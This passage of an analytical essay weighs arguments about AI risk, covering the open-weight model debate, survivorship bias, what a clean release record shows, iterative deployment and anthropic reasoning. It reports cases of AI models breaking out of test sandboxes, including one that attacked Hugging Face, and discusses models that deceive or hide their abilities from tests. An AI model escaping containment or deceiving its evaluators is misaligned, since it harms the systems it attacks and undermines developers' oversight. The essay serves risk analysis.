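Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but considers it close enough to use while studying the exceptions. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai suggested that it was really a goal to work toward. Christiano replied that he meant it as a premise for an argument, as in "under this assumption, the AI would produce an acceptable outcome". The condition is legitimate when it is stated openly like this.

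He adds that a large majority doesn't need to copy a dangerous minority's strategy if it can stop the minority. Stopping them is harder with open-weight models, because nobody can find and delete every copy.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). American technology companies responded with an open letter dated July 24 (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). By early August, 235 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Anthropic (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

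The signatories argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI, increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single provider. They concede that nobody controls the weights after release and that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they say defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that more people can find and fix flaws in an open model. They also point out that closed models can be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

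They promise control over suppliers, data and costs. They don't discuss what happens if the AI stops obeying its users, although they mention that closed models might fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That works for products a company can recall, but it is too late to withdraw an open model once it has caused a catastrophe.

A year earlier, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Users can remove a model's safeguards cheaply by training it on new data, and well-meaning users can weaken them by accident while adapting the model for another purpose. So even if a developer releases an AI that does what people want, altered copies might not, and the developer can't repair them. Özcan and her colleagues propose deciding how widely to release each model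 according to its risks, and opening it only with credible evidence that people can manage those risks.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that most supporters of open weights don't expect AI to become much more capable than it is now. If they are right, they have little reason to worry about losing control of it, and their case is consistent. Mowshowitz wishes they would state this expectation, so that readers who expect much more powerful AI could see where they disagree. He also thinks the comparison with open-source software is weak, because programmers can read and correct source code, but nobody can check the billions of numbers in a model's weights line by line.

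In an essay published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei explains why he disagrees with parts of the letter. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defense would take years to deploy even in the best case. He repeats his call for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

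Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, so this proposal also depends on China taking part. The tests must also catch a model that deliberately hides its abilities, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. They may show how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly governments could distribute a vaccine, which Amodei's example also depends on.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database software Redis, replied on his blog, antirez. He agrees that AI might cause human extinction, but thinks the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading company while it tests a new model. He cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its guardrails and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. He also notes that one employee could leak a secret model, which would fit in a few terabytes. Open models, by contrast,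 usually appear after similar closed ones have been available for some time.

Critics of open models often assume that a closed model will stay secure and in responsible hands, and Sanfilippo's argument exposes that assumption. Özcan and her colleagues, for example, propose a rule that would require evidence that opening a model is safe, but not that keeping it closed is safe. Sanfilippo thinks a few chief executives who lack the necessary background and legitimacy are making decisions for all of humanity, and he wants an international safety organization to judge whether models are safe enough.

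But releasing a model can do harm even if it might have leaked anyway. If a closed model has a 20% chance of leaking, keeping it closed prevents the release four times out of five. Sanfilippo also suggests that developers can make open models safer by leaving dangerous biology out of their training data, but that works only if every developer does it and nobody puts the knowledge back.

### What a complete case for openness must show

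*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) weighs the harms of releasing open-weight models against the benefits. Greenblatt wrote it after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its newest model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. He asked what would happen if companies published the weights of models that could do this.

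Greenblatt estimates that such releases would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID, which he says killed around 30 million. An added 0.1% annual chance of a pandemic that size would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. His total is higher, presumably because he puts the added chance somewhat above 0.1% and because some pandemics could be much worse.

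Releases could also reduce the risk of AI takeover. Outside researchers can study and retrain an open model in ways that companies rarely allow with closed ones, and the public can see what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other AI dangers to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. That is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, so reducing the total by one part in 16,000 would prevent as many deaths as a year of releases would cause. He thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harms.

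The same arithmetic can also be used to argue against release. Open models help outsiders make AI more powerful as well as safer, and one commenter noted that they could give a country like North Korea abilities it couldn't develop alone. If this raised the total by one part in 16,000, it would double the harm from a year's releases. Greenblatt's conclusion depends less on the 100,000 deaths than on whether releases raise or lower the risk of takeover, which is much harder to estimate.

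Another commenter doubted the main benefit because safety researchers had barely used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and mostly used smaller ones, which are less dangerous to publish. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was very uncertain, but expected researchers to use larger models over time. Companies could also provide much of this benefit by giving researchers deeper access to closed models, as Mowshowitz recommends, although this makes leaks more likely.

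Greenblatt says that if he expected people to handle future risks well, the releases probably wouldn't be worth the deaths, because there would be less takeover risk to reduce. So people who assume success can overlook the best argument for openness as well as the best argument against it.

He wouldn't campaign for these releases, since the deaths are likely and the benefits uncertain. He also expects release to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. Applying his conclusion to the much stronger models of 2026 requires showing that they haven't reached either point.

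His estimate of 100,000 deaths also assumes that closed models have good safeguards. If they don't, terrorists could use the closed models instead, and publishing the weights would add fewer deaths.

Theft matters in a similar way. Let $R$ be the increase in the chance of success from outside research and public awareness, and $M$ the decrease from misuse and faster racing. Let $q$ be the chance that someone would steal the weights of a closed model and do as much harm, without sharing the model with researchers. Release raises the chance of success if:

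$$R > (1-q)M$$

Suppose $R$ is 3 percentage points and $M$ is 4. If the closed model is perfectly secure, release lowers the chance of success by one point. If the chance of theft is 25%, release makes no difference, and if it is 50%, release raises the chance of success by one point. Supporters of openness must therefore estimate $M$, and critics must estimate $q$, the chance of theft. Both must also count harms short of extinction, such as the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate, which make success less valuable even if they don't make it less likely.

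Because nobody can undo a release, uncertainty is a reason to wait. Suppose releasing a model is equally likely to raise the chance of success by two percentage points or lower it by two. Releasing it now would gain nothing on average. If a year of testing would reveal which is true, the developer could release the model only if that helps, for an average gain of one point. Even if the delay halved the benefit, the average gain would still be half a point. But waiting can also have permanent effects, because a company that gains enough power from a closed model in that year may never have to share it.

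## Deployment without disaster and survivorship bias

Inferring that AI is safe from a record of successful releases risks survivorship bias. In this section, a release is a "success" if it doesn't lead to a catastrophe. Some people make this inference because companies have released one powerful model after another and none has caused a catastrophe. If they were right, developers would have less reason to spend a year testing a model. Survivorship bias is easiest to measure in fields where researchers can recover the missing failures.

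### Planes that didn't return

During the Second World War, the mathematician Abraham Wald worked out how to estimate which parts of a plane were most vulnerable to enemy fire, using damage data only from planes that came back. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a reprint of his wartime memoranda, gives a hypothetical mission in which 400 planes set out and 359 return. Of those that return, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four.

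On the returning planes, the engines make up 27% of the exposed area but have only 19% of the hits. If enemy fire is equally likely to strike any part of that area, some engine hits are missing from the data because many of the planes that took them crashed. An officer who looked only at the hit counts might miss this and want more armor on the fuselage, which has 78 hits to the engines' 39.

Wald first estimated $q$, the chance that a plane survives a single hit. He assumed that only enemy fire brought planes down and that earlier hits didn't make a plane easier to destroy. If every hit had been harmless, $68/q$ planes would have come back with exactly one hit, $29/q^2$ with two, and so on. These numbers must add up to 160, because 240 of the 400 planes escaped without a hit:

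$$\frac{68}{q}+\frac{29}{q^2}+\frac{12}{q^3}+\frac{10}{q^4}=160$$

The solution is about 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane about 15% of the time. To get the chance of surviving a hit on one part, Wald multiplied 0.85 by that part's share of the hits on returning planes and divided by its share of the plane's area. For the engines, this is 0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269, or about 0.61.

| Part of the plane | Share of area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
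|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 27% | 2% |

A hit on the engines is nearly eight times as dangerous as a hit on the fuselage, even though the returning planes have half as many holes in the engines as in the fuselage.

In the popular version of this story, Wald tells the generals to put armor on the engines. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no such advice in Wald's memoranda, which are purely technical. But Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later confirmed that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Wald could correct the mistake because he knew how many planes had taken off.

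Financial researchers have measured the same bias in real data. Mutual funds that perform badly tend to disappear, often by merging into other funds, so a list of today's funds leaves out many of the worst. Elton, Gruber and Blake avoided this problem in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1995) by tracking funds that existed at the end of 1976, whether or not they lasted. They returned to the data in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001). Of 188 large stock funds, 42 had merged by the end of 1993. After adjustment for risk, the survivors trailed the market by 0.13% a year, while the funds that merged trailed it by 2.88%. Leaving out the funds that disappeared inflates average performance by 0.4 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on the period, which can make funds that trail the market appear to beat it.

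They also checked a database with "Survivor Bias Free" in its title. It listed 154 small funds but had no monthly returns for 51 of them, and all but one of those 51 had merged or closed. Anyone who used the monthly returns therefore still left out many failures, even though the database listed them.

The bias can be much larger for estimates of rare disasters than for averages. Much of what investors believe about the long-term safety of stocks comes from the United States, which had an unusually successful century. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) compared 39 national markets from 1921 to 1996. American stocks gained 4.3% a year after inflation, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%.

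In *Stocks for the Long Run?*, Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021) assembled about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries, including periods of war, hyperinflation and closed stock exchanges. They included each country from the point when investors at the time could have recognized it as developed, so its later success or failure didn't affect the choice. They estimated a 12.1% chance that someone who held stocks for 30 years would lose money after inflation. The estimate from American data alone was 1.2%, so people who relied on the most successful country's record would have underestimated the risk tenfold.

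### Technologies that people once feared

In a public debate on AI risk in June 2023, Yann LeCun recalled that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once believed train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at 50 kilometers an hour. Marc Andreessen made a similar point that month in an essay for his investment firm, a16z, writing that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet had each set off a moral panic.

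Their examples suggest this argument:

1. People usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

Critics objected in 2023 that the examples support the first premise only because they are all technologies that turned out to be acceptably safe. A fuller list would include airships for mass transport, pesticides that poisoned people and food additives that caused cancer. People rarely think of these when they look for technologies their ancestors feared, because the fears were justified and people stopped using the technologies.

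Suppose 100 new technologies drew serious warnings, and the warnings were right about 30 of them. If people then abandoned 25 of those 30, a list of the technologies still in use would have 75 entries, and the warnings would appear wrong about 93% of the time instead of the true 70%. The objection doesn't show that AI is dangerous, since someone who listed only airships and pesticides could make an equally flawed argument for the opposite conclusion.

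Andreessen partly anticipated this objection. He conceded that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, and that a moral panic doesn't mean there is nothing to worry about. His main reason for dismissing the risk of extinction was that AI is a machine with no goals of its own. He used the history mostly to explain why people are afraid.

LeCun also cites technologies that people were right to fear. He told The Hub that engineers in the 1950s seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, and that people dropped these projects because they were too dangerous. These cases weaken the claim that warnings are usually wrong, but they support a different argument for optimism, that people notice dangerous technologies and stop in time. That argument holds only if the danger becomes clear before anyone builds the technology or while people can still withdraw it.

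The old fears also differed from the current ones. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers demanded that electric companies bury their overhead wires after several people had died. Neither group thought humanity was in danger. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, but physicists examined the possibility and agreed the collider was safe. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues showed that AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI.

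People have also prevented some disasters by acting on warnings. Programmers feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail in the year 2000. They spent years repairing the software, and little went wrong. People now often cite the episode as a false alarm.

A better defense of the historical argument is that most technologies were dangerous at first and became safe through repeated failure and repair. There are far more ways to build a bad engine than a good one. Engines caught fire many times before engineers learned to prevent most fires and contain the rest, and even fighter jets carry the extra weight of fire-suppression equipment. LeCun said that asking in 2023 how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make turbojets safe.

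This reply explains why so many feared technologies became safe without assuming that the fears were foolish. But it relies on engineers still being around to try again after a failure. They are, because a burning engine destroys a vehicle and even the worst fire destroys only a city. The same reasoning applies to AI only if people could recover from its worst failures, and we can't learn that from the history of engines.

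### How much a clean record shows

AI's own history may seem more relevant. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* describes "a collective waking up amongst the AI doomers" and suggests one cause may be the lack of ill effects from a constant stream of new models. Other critics accuse safety advocates of raising false alarms, since companies keep releasing models and the world hasn't ended.

The accusation of crying wolf is fair against anyone who predicted that a particular model would cause a disaster, but such predictions are hard to find. A 2023 open letter called for companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but it did not claim that the next model would be catastrophic. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it was concerned about misuse such as disinformation. Some safety groups did propose strict rules for models no more powerful than ones already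 in use, and those proposals made later warnings easier to dismiss. Marcus worries in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that exaggerated claims could leave people unprepared when AGI does arrive.

How much a clean record counts against a warning depends on how large a risk the warning claimed. If someone had said that each new model had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten releases without one would be strong evidence against them, because on their estimate the chance of that was only about 1 in 1,000. If they had put the risk at 1% per model, the chance of ten releases without a catastrophe would have been about 90%.

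Statisticians have a simple rule for the risk that a clean record can't exclude. Suppose that every release has the same probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, whatever happened in earlier releases. The chance of $n$ releases without a catastrophe is $(1-p)^n$. At a confidence level of 95%, we look for the value of $p$ that would make such a record only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

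The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 30 clean releases, the limit is about 10%, and after 300 it is about 1%. It would take about three million clean releases to show in this way that the risk is below one in a million. These limits are the highest plausible risks given the record rather than best estimates, and the true risk could be zero.

The rule also assumes that somebody would notice every failure. If people notice only one in ten, the limit rises from $3/n$ to $30/n$. An AI system that copied itself to a hidden server or inserted a flaw into widely used software might cause no visible harm for years. Failures can go unnoticed in this way even when they leave plenty of people alive to observe them.

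A more serious difficulty is that the trials must be of the same kind. A factory can test 300 identical valves and learn about the next one. AI companies release each new model because it can do things that earlier models couldn't, and those new abilities may be what makes it dangerous. A model that can't plan an attack on a power grid will pass every test of whether it would carry one out, but those results don't show what a later model that can plan one would do.

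Suppose we send heavier and heavier trucks across a bridge whose breaking load we initially think is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 tonnes. Twenty trucks cross safely, the first weighing one tonne and the last 20. The $3/n$ rule would put an upper limit of about 15% on the next truck's chance of breaking the bridge, whatever the truck weighed. But the breaking load is now equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 100 tonnes, so a 21-tonne truck has a one in 80 chance of breaking the bridge, and a 40-tonne truck has a one in four chance.

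The number of safe crossings doesn't matter here, because we would have learned just as much from a single 20-tonne truck. Small increases in load are safer than large ones, but a company that keeps making them will still reach the breaking load if there is one. The bridge is also an easier case than AI in one respect, because engineers can weigh a truck before it crosses, while AI developers have only rough measures of which abilities make a model dangerous.

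The record of AI releases is strong evidence against the view that models like those already in wide use would quickly cause a catastrophe under existing safeguards. It can also provide good estimates of failure rates on common tasks, because people use each model so often. If a model has handled three million similar requests without revealing a customer's password, the rate of such leaks is probably below one in a million, as long as someone would have noticed them and future requests are similar. That figure wouldn't apply to attackers who search for the rare request that works.

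### Learning from each release

Some AI companies treat gradual release as a way to make AI safe. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it said it used to see AGI as a single moment when AI would suddenly become able to transform the world. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Gradual release also gives people time to adapt.

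There is a good case for this approach. Laboratory tests can't reproduce everything that millions of users will try. If a company kept its models secret for five years and then released only the latest one, it would face all the problems at once, with a much more powerful system. In the bridge example, this would be like sending the 40-tonne truck across first.

But a company can learn from a failure only if people notice it and survive it. It also needs enough time to fix the fault before the next release, and the fix has to work on more capable models. OpenAI makes this last condition plausible by assuming continuous progress. If abilities improve in sudden jumps, the lessons from one model may not apply to the next.

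The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that safety researchers should concentrate on futures where these conditions don't hold. If people can find and fix AI's problems by trial and error, as engineers normally do, humanity will probably survive anyway, so most of the danger is in futures where trial and error fails. AI might become powerful too quickly for anyone to respond, or it might behave well only until it no longer needs to. People might also keep rewarding AI for results that look good to them, which would teach it to hide problems instead of solving them.

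Wentworth's conclusion resembles the "firefighting" strategy for choosing between AI timelines, and it has the same weakness. Suppose there is a 70% chance that trial and error works, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 5%, and a 30% chance that it fails, in which case the risk is 60%. The first case contributes 3.5 percentage points to the total risk and the second contributes 18. If a project removed a tenth of the risk in each case, 84% of the reduction would come from the case where trial and error fails. But a system for reporting AI incidents might halve the risk where trial and error works and do nothing otherwise, which would lower the total risk by 1.75 points. A theoretical project that removed a twentieth of the risk where trial and error fails would lower it by only 0.9 points.

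People can also influence whether trial and error works. Slower releases and better monitoring make failures easier to notice and survive, which might turn what looks like one of Wentworth's bad cases into a good one. Researchers can study deception in weak models, including ones they deliberately trained to deceive, before a stronger model could do much harm. *Munk Debate on AI*, a commentary on the 2023 debate, suggests that an empirical, step-by-step approach may be the most realistic path to safety.

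Skeptics may also doubt that any single failure could be final. An AI system could cause such a failure only if it had a large advantage over people and over the other AI systems they still controlled. It would also need either enough computing power and other resources to use that advantage before anyone could respond, or a way to trick people into helping it. Someone who thinks this is very unlikely can reasonably trust trial and error, but that confidence comes from a view about how powerful AI will become, not from the record of past releases.

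LeCun, for example, told The Hub that engineers would begin with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a "sandbox" (an isolated computing environment) with the ability to turn them off, and gradually make them smarter. He added that if people couldn't make AI safe, they wouldn't build it. The plan depends on the sandbox containing the systems, and on people treating any breach as a failure.

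### Lucky escapes

People often treat a narrow escape as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, including NASA staff, to judge a manager's decisions on an unmanned space mission. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't.

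Richard Feynman had described the same mistake in his appendix to the official report on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which the seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that engineers hadn't designed the seals to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

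NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle's 25th mission. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. The 24 earlier flights couldn't show which estimate was right, because even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would be safe. The O-ring erosion found after some of those flights was much better evidence, and it was available before the accident. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions when the program ended in 2011.

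AI companies now have similar evidence to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, and several governments met with their banks to discuss the danger. By mid-May, many experts thought the alarm had been excessive. Newport pointed out in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Anthropic had already reported more than 500 previously unknown flaws found by an earlier model, so the ability wasn't new.

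*The Drill*, an essay written soon afterward, accepts that people had overestimated the danger from Mythos but warns readers not to mistake "the absence of a disaster for the presence of a defence". No public institution had shown that it could handle a dangerous model, because none had needed to act on this one. The US government had prepared a modest executive order on inspecting advanced models and then abandoned it.

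Both interpretations can be right, because Newport's is about how dangerous the model was and the essay's is about how well governments would have coped with a more dangerous one. The lack of attacks is weak evidence on either point, because Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos and we can't tell what would have happened if anyone had been able to use it.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Sanfilippo cited, was a real failure. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit vulnerable software when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face contacted the police before it knew where the attack had come from. The breach was serious but did limited immediate harm. Many people called it a "warning shot", and Booth notes that similar behavior in a hospital or power grid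 could have been much worse.

A supporter of iterative deployment could find the incident reassuring, since people noticed the failure, survived it and could fix the cause. Many people who work on AI were more alarmed. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter afterward asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

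OpenAI strengthened its test security, but in September its AI agents escaped from a sandbox again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the earlier upgrades were insufficient. The reassuring interpretation of the July failure depended on OpenAI being able to learn from it and fix the problem, and the first attempt didn't work. The second escape also gave OpenAI another chance to find the fault before it did greater damage.

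The record still looks clean if we count only catastrophes, but counting escapes gives a more useful estimate of the risk, just as the eroded seals were more informative to NASA than its safe landings. If AI systems escaped six times a year and each escape had a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, the annual risk would be about 6%. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be more likely than not.

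## What survivors can infer from having survived

People have survived ice ages, huge volcanic eruptions and the Cold War. That does not by itself show that these events were unlikely to wipe them out, because only survivors can look back. In this section, success means that observers are still alive to do so.

Some people think humanity's record of survival shows almost nothing about how lucky we have been, because nobody would be here to discuss a nuclear war or a laboratory accident that had killed everyone. On this view, our history would look the same whether our ancestors needed a little luck or an enormous amount.

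This is a form of anthropic reasoning, which accounts for the fact that people can observe evidence only where people exist. Nobody can observe their own extinction, but that doesn't mean we can learn nothing about the risk from having survived.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the argument its best-known mathematical form. Let $P$ be the probability that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and let $Q$ be the chance that observers survive it. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is:

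$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{observers}) = \frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and intelligent life survives an eruption one time in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, and intelligent life survives on about 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50, or 9%, had an eruption. If the observers take that 9% as the chance of an eruption, they will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

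The underestimate grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier:

| Chance that observers survive an eruption | Share of surviving planets with an eruption | True chance (50%) divided by that share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0% | 0% | No limit |

The "shadow" is the set of past events that nobody could discover, because they would have prevented anyone from existing now. For example, we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometer asteroid that struck Earth in the last million years. Ćirković and colleagues think the shadow affects risk estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on Earth's history. Evidence from elsewhere reduces the problem. Astronomers can, for instance, estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know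 about nearby stars.

The bottom row of the table matters for some physics experiments. Physicists have considered whether a particle accelerator could trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. In 1983, Hut and Rees argued that accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years, and the Earth and Moon were still here. Ćirković and colleagues replied that nobody could have observed any other result, so the survival of the Earth and Moon gives no reassurance.

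### Why the shadow may cancel out

The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues that this calculation accounts for what survivors will usually find in their past but leaves out how likely anyone was to survive. Long survival is more likely if catastrophes are rare, so it is evidence that they are rare.

Suppose an eruption ends intelligent life nine times out of ten, and we find one eruption in the last eleven periods of our history. The true rate could be one eruption every two periods or one every eleven. The anthropic shadow appears when we take our survival for granted. Our record is then about 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate, because one eruption in eleven periods is typical of planets that survive the higher rate.

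But life had a 0.14% chance of lasting eleven periods at the higher rate, compared with 39% at the lower one. Survival therefore favors the lower rate by about 281 to 1. Dividing 281 by 3.9 leaves the lower rate ahead by 72 to 1, the same odds we would get by counting the eruptions and ignoring how deadly they were.

The two effects always cancel in this model. If $k$ eruptions happened in $n$ periods and life survived them all, the probability of that history is proportional to:

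$$P^k(1-P)^{n-k}\,Q^k$$

The factor $Q^k$ is the same for every value of $P$, so it can't favor one eruption rate over another. Someone who looks only at the shadow leaves out the strong evidence for a low rate that survival already provided. Thomas compares this mistake to judging a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* shows the same cancellation in an example where nobody dies. Suppose each catastrophe might permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who see a blue sky have probably had fewer catastrophes than average, but a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare. Once they have counted the catastrophes in their past, they can learn nothing more about the rate from the color of the sky.

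A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that people could have seen a green sky, whereas nobody could have seen their own extinction. Thomas answers with Jill, who lives on Mars and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She studies Earth's history and estimates the eruption rate from it in the ordinary way. Jack, who lives on Earth and knows the same history, should reach the same estimate, because the fact that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill has no obvious bearing on volcanoes.

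Jill's case also helps distinguish the anthropic shadow from ordinary survivorship bias. In another of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten people who are 100 years old and eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has died of a heart attack, but this shows little about the diet because the researcher chose them for having survived. If the researcher had picked the ten at random in their youth and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Nobody searched through many planets and chose Earth because it had survived, so we can't assume our case is like the first.

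If Thomas is right, the managers of an AI company learn something from earlier releases that would have killed them if they had gone wrong, and they learn as much as an observer on Mars would. That may still be very little, because the record of safe releases is short.

### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom fire and miss. The prisoner has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Leslie thought it plainly inadequate to say that nothing needs explaining because a dead prisoner wouldn't be wondering about it.

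Suppose the prisoner had thought there was a one in a million chance that the marksmen had agreed to miss, and that each would otherwise miss one time in ten. The chance of all fifty missing by accident is one in $10^{50}$, so the prisoner should now be almost certain that they had agreed. The prisoner could not have lived to observe the other outcome, but that doesn't weaken the evidence.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point with two guns. One fires on 999 of every 1,000 trigger pulls, and the other fires on one. You pick a gun at random, play Russian roulette and survive. Your survival is strong evidence that you picked the safer gun, so you're better off keeping it for a second round. Before the first round, people who plan to keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both, while people who plan to switch have about a one in 1,000 chance, because their plan includes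 a round with the dangerous gun.

A commenter, Jonas Moss, argued that survivors should treat their survival as given because they could never find themselves dead. He moved toward the essay's position because of the example of switching guns. He agreed that it seems incoherent to ignore the possibility of death when learning about a risk but consider it when deciding what to do.

Survival can be evidence about a risk even when it needs no special explanation. Suppose 2,000 people play one round, half with each gun. About 999 survive with the safer gun and about one with the dangerous gun. It isn't surprising that someone survived with the dangerous gun, since 1,000 people used it. But each survivor who doesn't know which gun they had should be 99.9% sure it was the safer one.

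By contrast, a player who knows they used the dangerous gun learns nothing more about the risk by surviving, because they already knew it was 99.9%. They may still wonder whether someone tampered with the gun. If they become convinced nobody did, they can only conclude that they were lucky.

A commenter on Thomas's paper raised a harder case. Suppose 99.9% of planets can't support life. In a universe with enough planets, some will still be suitable, and any observers will live on those. So it isn't surprising that we live on one, and our doing so is poor evidence that most planets are suitable. The same reasoning might apply to survival if many planets have faced the same dangers, since there would be survivors somewhere even if the risk was high.

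### Self-sampling and self-indication

Philosophers have proposed two main rules for such cases, and the standard wording of both comes from Bostrom. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, you treat your own existence as evidence for theories that imply more observers exist.

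To see how they differ, suppose the universe contains 1,000 planets with people on them, and all face the same danger. At first, we think it equally likely that 90% or only 1% of them will survive. Every planet has the same population before the danger, and the planets that survive have that population again afterward. We find ourselves living after the danger.

| How we reason | Odds that the danger was low |
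|---|---|
| Self-indication | 90 to 1 |
| Self-sampling from everyone who lives before or after the danger | 48 to 1 |
| Self-sampling only from people who live after it | 1 to 1 |

Self-indication favors the low-risk universe because it contains 900 planets of people in our position, compared with ten in the high-risk universe. Under self-sampling from everyone, a random observer has a 47% chance of living after the danger in the low-risk universe and a 1% chance in the high-risk one. The last row is the only one in which survival is not evidence about which universe we are in, because everyone in that reference class has survived in both universes.

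If there is only one inhabited planet, self-sampling from everyone also gives odds of 90 to 1. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* uses a similar calculation to criticize the claim that surviving the Cold War is no evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Someone who starts out undecided between a 99% risk of extinction and a 10% risk should end up about 99% sure that the risk was 10%.

The full shadow therefore needs many inhabited planets and a reference class limited to observers at our stage of history. *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that this second condition is arbitrary. It isn't clear which aliens are at the same stage as us, since we could count from the formation of their planet, the beginning of life or the invention of language. The essay also argues that the shadow fails the standard Bostrom sets in *Anthropic Bias*, where he trusts an anthropic conclusion only if it holds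 for a reasonable range of reference classes.

A broader reference class leads to a different difficulty, the Doomsday Argument. In an example from Thomas's *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), humanity will die out after either 100 billion or 100 quadrillion people have lived, with a 50% chance of each. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. Under self-sampling, you were a million times as likely to be in that position if humanity dies out early, so you should be almost certain that it will.

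Self-indication cancels this result, because the longer future contains a million times as many people and your existence favors it by the same factor. But the rule is awkward when two theories of the universe fit all the evidence equally well and one implies a trillion times as many observers. It makes that theory a trillion times as likely as the other before anyone does an experiment to compare them.

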